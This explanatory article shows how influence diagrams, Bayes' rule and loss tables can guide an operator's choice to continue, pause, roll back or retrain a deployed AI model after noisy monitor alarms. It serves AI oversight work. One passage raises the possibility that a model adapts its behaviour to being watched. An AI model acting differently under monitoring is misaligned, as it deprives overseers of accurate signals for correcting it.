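# Influence diagrams and noisy anomaly detectors in the decision to pause, roll back or retrain a deployed AI model

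## The decision and the parts of an influence diagram

A company that runs an AI model for the public can watch it with an anomaly detector, an automatic monitor that raises an alarm (or gives a score) when the model's inputs or behaviour look abnormal. Such detectors are noisy, meaning that they sometimes raise an alarm when nothing is wrong and sometimes miss a fault. After an alarm, someone must choose what to do with the model before anyone knows whether it has a fault, or which one. An influence diagram is a tool for this kind of choice from decision analysis, the applied study of how to choose under uncertainty. It is a graph that combines what a decision-maker believes, can do and values, so that a person or a computer can work out the best action.

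### What the operator can do

After an alarm the operator has five main options, and they repair different things.

Continuing leaves the model in service unchanged, which is the right choice when the alarm was false. Investigating means that staff examine logs, outputs and recent changes while the model keeps serving users. Any harm continues in the meantime, but the investigation can reveal which repair would work.

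Pausing takes the model out of service until staff have examined it. This immediately stops both the harm and the useful work the model was doing. The fault remains after the pause unless someone has removed it.

Rollback puts an earlier version of the model back into service. This removes faults that arrived with the newer version, but not faults that both versions share or that lie outside the model, such as a broken data feed. Retraining trains the model further and deploys the result. It is the natural remedy for drift, which is a change since training in the model's inputs or in the relation between inputs and right answers. However, retraining is slow and expensive, and it may introduce new faults.

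An alarm alone does not determine how to respond. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) write in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* that "alarms are not actions", and complain that most monitoring systems raise an alarm without specifying a response. Choosing a response is difficult partly because different faults can produce the same alarm. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, give the example of data corruption, where an upstream failure alters the model's inputs. A detector that tracks the model's error rate may be unable to distinguish corruption from real drift. Retraining repairs the model after drift, but if the data are corrupted, it fits the model to bad data.

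The right response also depends on how severe the change is. The control rule in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) is based on the idea that a moderate change may only distort a model's stated probabilities, which recalibration can correct with little effort. A severe change may spoil the model's ranking of cases, and then only retraining helps. So the operator needs a way to choose among several actions after an ambiguous alarm that accounts for how likely each fault is and how much harm each mistake would do.

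### Nodes and arrows

In *Influence Diagrams* (2005), the founding paper on the subject, the decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson present an influence diagram as a formal description that a computer can process and that people without technical training can still read.

An influence diagram has three kinds of node. A chance node, usually drawn as an oval, stands for something uncertain. A decision node, drawn as a rectangle, stands for something the decision-maker chooses. A value node, often drawn as a diamond, stands for how good or bad the outcome is.

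The meaning of an arrow depends on the kind of node it points to. An arrow into a chance node means that the node's probabilities may depend on whatever is at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a value node means that the value of the outcome depends on whatever is at the tail. An arrow into a decision node is called an information arc, and it means that the decision-maker will know the quantity at the tail when choosing. The arrows may never form a loop.

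Information arcs, the arrows into a decision node, show only what the decision-maker will have observed by the time of the decision. Newcomers tend to misread them as showing everything the decision depends on. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, points out that a good decision depends on every element of the diagram, including probabilities and values that have no arrow into the decision node. The diagram is also not a flow chart of steps.

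Each chance node in an influence diagram comes with a table of probabilities, with one set for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The value node has a function that assigns a number to each outcome. The decision node has only a list of options, because the calculation is used to choose among them.

The missing arrows in an influence diagram are its strongest claims. An arrow from one chance node to another means only that the first may be relevant to the second. Leaving that arrow out is a claim that the first adds no information about the second once the quantities that do have arrows into the second are known.

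Shachter gives an example of a mistaken assumption that was hidden in a model's mathematics. For years, the accepted model of bidding for contracts, published by Friedman in 1956, assumed that once a company knew its own bid, its competitors' bids gave no further information about the contract's value. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell found the error after analysing bids in which oil companies had overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast. Competitors' bids do give information about the contract's value, and a company that wins has reason to suspect that it bid too much. An influence diagram would have shown the assumption as a missing arrow between two nodes, where someone might have questioned it sooner.

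An arrow between chance nodes need not stand for a cause. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, note that ordinary influence diagrams show which quantities are informative about which others, and that this is adequate for making decisions. Still, it is safer to draw the arrows from cause to effect. Shachter illustrates this with a fuel tank and its gauge. The arrow between them could run either way and represent the same probabilities, but only filling the tank changes both the fuel level and the reading. Similarly, making a detector less sensitive reduces the number of alarms without changing the number of faults.

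According to Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011), in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute first used influence diagrams in 1973 to help the US Defense Intelligence Agency judge whether to put more intelligence resources into the Persian Gulf; Miller devised the notation and Howard came up with the name. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recounts that Howard and Matheson's paper on the diagrams circulated as a 1981 technical report and was not published in a journal until 2005. Decision trees, the older tool, need a separate branch for every combination of events and choices, so they soon grow too large to draw.

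### The basic diagram for a detector alarm

Four nodes are enough for the choice that follows an alarm.

| Node | Kind | Possible values | Arrows into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault state | chance | no fault, or one of several faults | none |
| Detector reading | chance | alarm or no alarm, or a score | from the fault state |
| Action | decision | continue, investigate, pause, roll back, retrain | from the detector reading (an information arc) |
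| Loss | value | a cost in some common unit | from the fault state and from the action |

The fault state is what is actually wrong with the model, if anything. It influences the detector's reading. The operator chooses an action after seeing the reading, and the loss depends on both the fault and the action. For instance, the loss from pausing a dangerous model differs from the loss from pausing a sound one.

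Shachter calls this shape prototypical and illustrates it with a holidaymaker who hears a weather forecast before booking an activity and whose enjoyment will depend on the activity and the weather. He also uses it for a medical screening test, where the disorder replaces the weather and the treatment replaces the activity. Howard and Matheson's paper has a similar diagram with a graded set of actions, much like the operator's. Alaluusua (2020), a seminar presentation titled *Influence Diagrams*, works through their example of a chemical that may be toxic. The options are to permit, restrict or ban it, at a direct cost of nothing, $1 million or $5 million, and a laboratory test can give imperfect information beforehand.

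Each arrow missing from the basic diagram is an assumption about detectors and models, and some are safer than others. No arrow runs from the fault state to the action, because nobody observes the fault directly. If there were such an arrow, the operator would know the fault state before acting, which Shachter calls clairvoyance. No detector could be worth more than the improvement this knowledge would bring.

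The diagram has no arrow from the reading to the loss, so a false alarm causes harm only through what the operator does in response. This simplification is fair for a single alarm but works less well when alarms are so frequent that staff stop reading them.

The diagram also has no arrow from the action to the fault state, because the fault state is the model's condition when the detector takes its reading. The loss accounts for any effect the action then has on the fault.

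The diagram's riskiest omission is a path by which the monitor's presence, or the way the operator usually responds to its alerts, could change how the model behaves. Assuming that no such path exists is reasonable for a fuel gauge, but it may be wrong for an AI model that can adapt to being watched.

With only one decision node, the diagram also has to treat investigating as a final choice, so the loss for investigating must cover the delay and whatever repair usually follows. Adding a second decision node can separate investigation from repair. *Sequential Decisions*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, has an example in which someone receives a report of people leaving a building, may check for smoke, and then decides whether to call the fire department. When making the second decision, they know the report, whether they checked and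 what they saw. Similarly, an operator who investigates first would choose a repair knowing what they had found.

### Error rates, probabilities and expected utility

The operator needs three probabilities to fill in the tables. The base rate is the probability of a fault before anyone reads the detector. The true-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when there is a fault, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when there is none. In medicine, the base rate is called the prevalence of a disease, the true-alarm rate is the sensitivity of a test, and the false-alarm rate is one minus the test's specificity.

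Both error rates give the probability of an alarm for a known fault state. The operator sees the alarm but does not know the fault state, so they need the posterior, which is the probability of each fault state given the detector's reading. The posterior depends on the base rate as well as the two alarm rates, so the detector's quality alone does not determine it.

The same textbook has an umbrella problem with the same four nodes. Rain has a base rate of 30%. A "rainy" forecast, which corresponds to the alarm, occurs on 60% of the days when it rains and on 10% of the days when it does not. After such a forecast, the posterior probability of rain is 72%.

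The choice also depends on utility, a number for how good an outcome is. In this example, a dry day without the umbrella has a utility of 100, a dry day with it 20, a wet day with it 70 and a wet day without it 0. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Before any forecast, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, and taking it has 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 = 35, so leaving it is better. After a rainy forecast, the probabilities are 28% for a dry day and 72% for a wet one. The expected utility is then 28 for leaving the umbrella and 56 for taking it, so taking it is better.

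For a deployed model it is more natural to count losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed. If *f* stands for a fault state, *r* for the detector's reading and *a* for an action, the rule is to choose the action with the smallest

expected loss of *a* given *r* = sum over all *f* of P(*f* | *r*) × L(*f*, *a*),

where P(*f* | *r*) is the posterior probability of the fault and L(*f*, *a*) is the loss from taking that action when that fault is present.

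Under this rule, the best action can differ from the one that suits the most probable fault state. In the fire example, calling the fire department costs 200 and failing to call when there is a fire costs 5,000. Without a smoke check, calling is the better choice once the probability of a fire passes 4%, even though a fire is still very unlikely. An operator may likewise be right to pause a model that is probably sound.

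### Known parts and recent relatives

The method combines the influence diagram and expected-utility rule from decision analysis, the error rates used to describe any diagnostic test, and actions that people who run machine-learning systems routinely take. Recent papers on retraining and rollback use much the same decision logic, mostly without the diagram.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the simplest version of the decision, in which the only options are to retrain or keep the current model. They look for the retraining schedule that minimizes the expected cost of the model's errors over a period plus the total cost of retraining. They object to retraining at every alarm because an alarm does not reflect cost. They report that alarm-driven methods trigger retraining far too often when it is expensive.

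Lamaakal and colleagues' system comes closer to the full diagram. It keeps a posterior over four states (no drift, a change in the inputs, a change in what the right answers are, and a change confined to a subgroup) and picks the action with the highest expected utility, within limits on budget and on how often it may retrain or roll back. As a safeguard separate from the utility calculation, the system also checks a small random sample of recent answers against the truth and computes an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is too high, the model stops answering and hands its cases to a fallback, which is the closest this design comes to a pause.

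Sadeghian and colleagues use the list of actions most like the operator's: continue, retrain, alert a human, or roll back. They assign each action a cost, by default 5% of the cost of retraining for an alert and 20% for a rollback, and score a policy by its correct predictions minus these costs. They judge the system by expected utility, but it does not choose actions that way, because it triggers them at fixed thresholds that ignore the costs. In tests on 13 data streams, policies that retrained freely did best when the cost of retraining was low. When the cost was higher, the graduated policy simultaneously beat all three alternatives (detector-triggered retraining, periodic retraining and doing nothing) on four of the streams, each within a limited range of costs. Rollback also has a narrower meaning in their system, which can only withdraw a newly retrained model that is still on trial.

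All three papers deal with models whose predictions can later be checked against the right answers, or at least a sample of them, so operators can eventually count the errors. An operator whose model writes code or talks with users often has no such record and must get the fault probabilities and the detector's error rates some other way.

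## From a detector reading to the probability of a fault

A detector measures something that tends to differ between sound and faulty models. The operator can use Bayes' rule to infer the probability of a fault from this measurement, but the result is only as reliable as the link between the measurement and the harm.

### What detectors measure

Some detectors examine only the model's inputs. They compare a recent batch with a reference batch from a period when the model worked well, and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. Others examine the model's outputs, such as its confidence in its answers. The system built by Lamaakal and colleagues does both. It measures how much the inputs have changed and whether the model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible answers, which indicates lower confidence. When the right answers arrive later, it also measures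 whether the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown.

A model already computes its confidence, so collecting it takes almost no extra work, but it can be weak evidence. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored a small language model while it solved mathematics problems. One monitor used the model's own word probabilities, and another used scores from a separate model trained to check mathematical steps. With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the checking model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the word probabilities caught about half.

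A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones were about as accurate as a full language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But older probe designs, trained on short prompts, did badly on long ones.

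A second AI model can also read the conversation and judge it. This works best when its training matches the task. In one of Schirmer and colleagues' tests, a monitor trained on similar data caught nearly all harmful outputs, while in another, a general-purpose safety model caught fewer than 80%. In a harder test from *PreAct-Bench* (2026), the monitor sees only the innocent-looking steps before an unethical act. Human readers averaged 0.91 on the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard, a specialised safety model, averaged between 0.18 and 0.26.

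Probes and judging models usually score one request or conversation at a time. An operator deciding what to do with the whole model needs a reading that covers a period, such as an alarm that goes off when the share of conversations flagged in a week exceeds a set limit.

### Why an anomaly is not the same as harm

An anomaly is a departure from the detector's reference data, and it may do no damage. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on models that make predictions from tables of data. They collected 14 changes in the data and counted as harmful the seven that cut the model's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. One of the harmless changes, in a dataset for predicting people's incomes, raised accuracy by 9.4 points, but 12 of the 15 standard detectors still raised an alarm in nearly every test on it.

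Nguyen and colleagues' own detector raised no alarm on the income records, but it almost always raised false alarms on two other harmless changes. They prove that some such errors are unavoidable. The model's accuracy depends on whether a change moves cases into the region where the model makes mistakes, but a detector that uses only the inputs responds to movement anywhere. It also misses the harm done when the right answers change but the inputs look the same.

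Even when an anomaly reflects a harmful change, its cause may be unclear. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening drops. If people really are listening less, more of them are likely to leave and the model may need retraining. But the drop could also come from a fault in the data pipeline that failed to match some users with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. Those users are no more likely to leave than before, and the remedy is to repair the pipeline rather than retrain the model.

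Leest and colleagues simulated both cases to see how much a wrong assumption about the cause matters. They estimated the model's current F1 score with a standard method that needs no new labels but assumes that the population has changed. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when listening habits had changed and by 0.16 when the pipeline had failed. In the second case, assuming that nothing had happened gave a smaller error of 0.09.

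### Bayes' rule for one alarm

Bayes' rule combines the base rate of each fault state with the probability of the reading in that state. With *f* for a fault state and *r* for the detector's reading, as before, it is

P(*f* | *r*) = P(*f*) × P(*r* | *f*) ÷ P(*r*),

where P(*r*) is the sum of P(*f*) × P(*r* | *f*) over all the fault states.

Suppose an operator reads one detector each week and considers three states of the model: no fault, a fault introduced by the latest update, or a fault caused by changed inputs. Harmless input changes count as no fault. The following probabilities are invented for illustration.

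| Fault state | Base rate | Probability of an alarm | Product of the two | Posterior after an alarm | Posterior after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.047 | 54% | 97.8% |
| Update fault | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 18% | 0.4% |
| Changed inputs | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.024 | 28% | 1.8% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.087 | 100% | 100% |

The products add up to 0.087, so the operator can expect an alarm in 8.7% of weeks. Dividing each product by 0.087 gives the posteriors. In 10,000 weeks, there would be about 870 with an alarm. The model would have no fault in 470 of those, because even a 5% false alarm rate produces many false alarms over 9,400 fault-free weeks.

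An alarm therefore raises the probability of some fault from 6% to 46%, so a fault is still less likely than not. People often expect a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for detectors of computer break-ins. The same is true here. If the detector caught every fault but kept its 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of no fault after an alarm would still be 44%. Halving the false-alarm rate without catching any more faults would lower it to 37%.

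When the detector raises no alarm, the probability of an update fault falls from 2% to about 0.4%, and that of changed inputs falls from 4% to about 1.8%. Changed inputs remain more likely because they are more common to begin with and the detector misses them twice as often.

The alarm is much less useful for identifying which fault is present. Changed inputs were twice as probable as an update fault before the reading, and they are still one and a half times as probable after it. To separate the two cases in the streaming example, an operator would split "changed inputs" into a real change, with a base rate of, say, 3%, and a broken pipeline, with a base rate of 1%. If each sets off the detector 60% of the time, their posteriors after an alarm are about 21% and 7%, the same three-to-one ratio as before. Only an observation that is more probable in one case than in the other, such as a log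 of failed data transfers, can change that ratio.

### What a score adds to an alarm

Bayes' rule is shorter when written with odds, the probability of one state divided by the probability of another. The odds after a reading equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reading in the first state divided by its probability in the second. In the example, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 for an update fault against no fault, and 12 for changed inputs against no fault.

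Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Every alarm then looks the same, however high the score was. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019) show how misleading this can be in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, using a blood-sugar test for diabetes. A result at or above the threshold of 98 has a likelihood ratio of 12, but a result of exactly 98 has a ratio of only 2.68. If 10% of the people tested have diabetes, the probability of diabetes is 57% for someone known only to have reached the threshold and about 23% for someone with a result of exactly 98.

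The operator can use the score in the same way. Suppose the detector's alarms divide into weak ones, just above the threshold, and strong ones, far above it. A sound model produces a weak alarm in 4% of weeks and a strong one in 1%. With an update fault, these figures are 20% and 60%, and with changed inputs they are 30% each. Each pair adds up to the alarm probability in the table, so this is the same detector, read in more detail.

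| Reading | No fault | Update fault | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Weak alarm | 70% | 7% | 22% |
| Strong alarm | 28% | 36% | 36% |

A strong alarm makes a fault more likely than not, and it doubles the probability of an update fault compared with an alarm of unknown strength. *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* measures how much information is lost when a score is reduced to yes or no. In two medical examples, one hypothetical and one based on estimates for a real heart test, the reduction discarded about a third of the information the test provided.

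Kramár and colleagues' system relies on the probe when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to a language model. In one configuration, it sent 8% of cases to the language model and made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

### Why a score is not a probability

Many detectors report a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 can be used as an 80% probability of a fault only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases with that score are faults. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers who use AI models as judges rely on the models' confidence being calibrated without checking that it is.

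The errors can be large. In *ObjexMT* (2025), models had to infer a manipulative user's real goal and state their confidence. When they stated at least 90% confidence, Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong 14.9% of the time and a large Qwen3 model 47.7%. Good detection also does not guarantee good calibration. In the tests in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the safety models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at classifying unsafe text, but their confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, which had the smallest average calibration error.

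Calibration alone is not enough. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports that two ways of asking a model for its confidence had small calibration errors because their scores clustered near the base rate. At the extreme, a detector that reported a 6% probability of a fault every week would be perfectly calibrated in the example above but useless to the operator.

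A score can also lose its calibration when the base rate changes. Suppose developers calibrate a detector on a test set in which half the cases are faulty. A score of 0.8 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4. In deployment, where only 6% of weeks have a fault, the same evidence gives a fault probability of about 20%.

The influence diagram avoids this problem because it uses the probability of each range of scores in each fault state, as in the example of weak and strong alarms. The score can be in any units and does not have to be a probability.

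An ordinary model update can make those probabilities inaccurate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying language model with a newer version. Across 18 tests covering 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, so a check of its ranking would have missed the problem.

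For the weekly detector, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% would raise the probability of "no fault" after an alarm from 54% to 78%. An operator who still assumed a 5% rate would overestimate the chance of a fault in the weeks after an update, when it is natural to suspect the new version.

### Several detectors

A second detector can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's, meaning that once the fault state is known, the first reading does not change the probabilities for the second. Two such detectors will still often agree, because both respond to real faults. In the example, a second detector with the same rates would alarm in 8.7% of all weeks but in 34% of the weeks when the first one did.

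When two detectors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two alarms together give a likelihood ratio of 16 × 16 = 256 for an update fault against no fault, and 12 × 12 = 144 for changed inputs against no fault. The probability of "no fault" falls from 54% after one alarm to 8% after two, while the probability of an update fault rises to 43% and that of changed inputs to 49%. But if the second detector copies the first, its alarm adds no information, and the probability of "no fault" stays at 54%.

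Real detectors usually fall between these extremes. Suppose that 4% of fault-free weeks bring a burst of unusual but harmless traffic, perhaps after a product launch. Each detector has an 80% chance of a false alarm in those weeks and just under 2% in other fault-free weeks. Each detector's overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, so testing them separately would not show that their errors are linked. However, both raise a false alarm in about 2.6% of fault-free weeks, about ten times as often as independent detectors would.

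| Relation between the detectors | Arrows into the second reading | Probability of no fault after two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | from the fault state | 8% |
| Both react to harmless traffic | from the fault state and from a "traffic" node | 47% |
| The second copies the first | from the first reading | 54% |

The middle row assumes that the detectors' errors are independent in weeks with a fault. Its "traffic" node is a chance node with arrows to both readings, because traffic affects both. If the operator can observe the traffic, the diagram should include an information arc from that node to the decision, so that the operator can discount alarms in weeks with unusual traffic.

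If nobody can name the shared cause, the operator can draw an arrow from the first reading to the second. The second detector then needs separate alarm probabilities for each result of the first. In sound weeks, these would be about 52% after an alarm and 2.5% after no alarm, which represent the same dependence as the traffic node. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* does this with medical tests, making each later test's probabilities depend on the earlier results. It warns that multiplying the tests' separate probabilities gives wrong conclusions when the tests are dependent.

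Dependence between detectors also makes the absence of alarms weaker evidence that the inputs are unchanged. If neither of two independent detectors raises an alarm, the probability of changed inputs falls to about 0.7%, but if the second detector always gives the same reading as the first, the probability stays at 1.8%.

There is good evidence that AI judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth as

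*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5. The formula measures how much independent evidence the panel provides and does not predict the accuracy of its majority vote.

Hossain and colleagues found that better judges were not more independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 and made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The two detectors in the traffic example have a correlation of about 0.49 in sound weeks, which is realistic, at least if judging text is a fair guide to monitoring a deployed model.

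It is less clear whether buying monitors from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer. But among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was about the same across companies (0.42) as within one (0.40). Pairing a leading model with a smaller open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the smaller models were much less accurate. A panel that mixed both kinds was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for the three leading models from different companies, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

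## Putting losses on outcomes and computing the best action

### The loss table

Besides the posterior, the operator needs a loss for each combination of action and fault. The table below continues the weekly detector example with invented figures. One hundred units is the harm a faulty update does if it stays in service until someone discovers it by other means.

| Action | No fault | Update fault | Changed inputs |
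|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Pause | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Roll back | 8 | 10 | 38 |
| Retrain | 12 | 60 | 14 |

The table omits investigating, because its loss depends on the repair that follows.

Leaving a sound model in service has a loss of zero, and all other losses are measured relative to that. Changed inputs do less harm than a faulty update because they only make the model less accurate on some requests.

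Rolling back always does 8 units of harm, since users lose the newer version's improvements and staff have to make the switch. If the update is faulty, it does another 2 units of harm before the switch is complete. If the inputs have changed, the older version receives the same inputs and makes the same mistakes, so the full 30 units of harm are added to the 8.

Retraining adds a loss of 12 units for computation, testing and the risk of new faults. When the inputs have changed, harm builds up slowly, so only 2 units occur before the retrained model is ready. A faulty update does its harm quickly and stays in service during the retraining, which may not remove the fault. The entry for retraining after a faulty update therefore includes 48 units of harm.

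The loss from pausing is 20 whatever the model's condition, because a model that is out of service does neither harm nor good. This is a simplification, since a sound model would probably return to service sooner than a faulty one. But using equal entries also avoids the common mistake of measuring losses from different baselines. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found this mistake in the cost table published with a dataset of German loan applicants. The table listed a cost to the bank of 0 for refusing someone who would have defaulted and 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid. Refusing leaves the bank with the same money either way, so the two entries should be equal.

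Elkan also notes that an operator never needs an action if another has an equal or lower loss in every column. This rule eliminates none of the four actions. Continuing is best for a sound model, rollback for a faulty update and retraining for changed inputs. Pausing is not best for any of these conditions, so it can be best only when the operator is unsure which one holds.

### The best action after each reading

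Weighting each loss from rolling back by its posterior after an alarm gives an expected loss of 0.540 × 8 + 0.184 × 10 + 0.276 × 38 = 16.6. The same calculation for the other actions and readings gives these expected losses:

| Reading | Continue | Pause | Roll back | Retrain | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.96 | 20 | 8.5 | 12.2 | continue |
| Alarm of unknown strength | 26.7 | 20 | 16.6 | 21.4 | roll back |
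| Weak alarm | 14.2 | 20 | 14.9 | 16.0 | continue |
| Strong alarm | 46.7 | 20 | 19.5 | 30.0 | roll back |
| Alarms from two independent detectors | 57.9 | 20 | 23.5 | 33.8 | pause |

If the operator knows only that there was an alarm, rollback is the best action, even though the model is probably sound and rollback does not repair the more probable of the two faults. It is best because it adds little loss when it is unnecessary and prevents the largest loss in the table.

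After alarms from two independent detectors, a fault is almost certain, but the two possible faults are about equally probable and need different repairs. Choosing either repair now would risk a large loss, so the operator should pause the model and find out which fault it has.

### Solving larger diagrams

The hand calculation above is a small case of a general method. Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) introduced an algorithm that solves any well-formed diagram directly, without first expanding it into a decision tree. Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, describes the steps. The algorithm removes one node at a time, starting with the chance nodes that nobody observes before the decision. It can remove a chance node only if no arrow leads from it to another chance node, so it first reverses any such arrow. In the weekly example there are four steps:

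1. Reverse the arrow from the fault state to the reading by applying Bayes' rule.
2. Remove the fault state by averaging the losses over the posteriors. The results are the first two rows of the table above.
3. Remove the decision by keeping the smallest loss for each reading and recording the action: 0.96 for continuing after no alarm and 16.6 for rolling back after an alarm.
4. Remove the reading by averaging these two losses according to how often each reading occurs: 0.913 × 0.96 + 0.087 × 16.6 = 2.3. This is the expected weekly loss under the best policy.

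Shenoy compares how much arithmetic a decision tree and an influence diagram need to solve a medical problem. A disease causes a condition, the condition causes a symptom, and a physician who sees only the symptom decides whether to treat. The decision tree takes 59 operations and the influence diagram 49. The difference is modest with three uncertain quantities, but a tree with 50 two-valued variables would have more than a quadrillion scenarios.

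These early algorithms assume that whoever makes a later decision remembers every earlier decision and the information behind it, which may not be true in an organisation. *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics* (Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of several agents who each read their own imprecise sensor and decide, without sharing information, whether to counteract an unknown load. Separate on-call teams that each watched one detector would be in the same position.

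Hankimaa and colleagues handle such cases by turning the diagram into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each observation and each possible action, a variable equals 1 if the strategy takes that action after that observation, and 0 otherwise. Only one of the variables for each observation can equal 1. General-purpose software then searches for the strategy with the highest expected utility.

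The best action is hard to compute when there are many paths. A path is one combination of values for all the chance and decision nodes. The weekly example has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 paths, and every added node multiplies that number. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by grouping paths that differ only in quantities nobody observes before a decision, which leaves eight groups in the weekly example.

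Terho and colleagues tested their method on a problem much like the operator's, in which someone with imperfect estimates of the condition of a turbine and its sensor chooses an inspection and then a level of maintenance. When each chance node had three possible values, their method took 2.6 seconds on average, compared with 42 seconds for the best earlier method. With six values, their method took about 18 minutes, while the earlier methods ran out of memory. In an oil-drilling problem, their method also ran out of memory once there were eight geological tests to choose from. An operator with many detectors would probably have to combine some or leave some out.

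### A threshold for two actions

With only two states and two actions, the operator can compare one probability with one fixed number. Let *p* be the probability of a fault. Suppose that acting when there is no fault costs *C* more than waiting, and that waiting when there is a fault costs *B* more than acting. The expected extra loss is (1 − *p*) × *C* from acting and *p* × *B* from waiting, so acting is better when

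*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*).

Elkan derives the same result for any table with two states and two actions. The table's four entries affect the decision only through this one threshold.

Two papers by Katz give versions of the threshold that seem to conflict. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining when the probability of a shift exceeds the churn cost (the loss from a needless retraining) divided by the bias cost (the loss from keeping an outdated model in service). The later paper, *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026), divides the churn cost by the sum of the churn cost and the cost of waiting.

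Both rules give the same answer if their costs are defined the same way. In the first paper, Katz uses illustrative costs of $1,000 for churn and $500 for each day with an outdated model. If the model would stay outdated for ten days, the bias cost is $5,000, so the first rule's threshold is 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2.

The second rule uses excess losses, meaning how much more the wrong action loses than the right one. After a real shift, waiting costs $5,000 and retraining costs $1,000, so the excess loss from waiting is $4,000. The threshold is 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 4,000), again 0.2. Someone who put the full $5,000 into the second formula would get 0.17 and retrain too readily.

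The two rules agree only when retraining costs the same in both states and removes all of the harm. If $1,000 of harm remained after retraining, the excess loss from waiting would be $3,000 and the correct threshold would be 0.25, but the first rule would still give 0.2. The rule that uses excess losses is therefore safer.

Applying the formula to the loss table shows why the operator should roll back so readily. Compared with continuing, rolling back increases the loss by 8 if the update is sound, whether or not the inputs have changed, and reduces it by 90 if the update is faulty. Rolling back is therefore better than continuing once the probability of an update fault passes 8 ÷ 98, or about 8%. An alarm of unknown strength raises that probability to 18%, but a weak alarm raises it only to about 7.5%, so the operator should continue after a weak alarm. Retraining requires much stronger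 evidence. If changed inputs were the only possible fault, retraining would be worthwhile only if the probability that the inputs had changed was above 12 ÷ 28, or about 43%.

Katz tested cost-based retraining on simulated data in the later paper. One policy estimated the expected loss from waiting and retrained when this exceeded the cost of retraining. It beat a well-tuned fixed schedule in 67 of 72 scenarios in which conditions changed, but it beat CUSUM, a standard alarm method that adds up recent shortfalls in performance, in only six. A simpler policy, which retrained when a measure of the model's staleness exceeded a set limit, beat CUSUM in 58.

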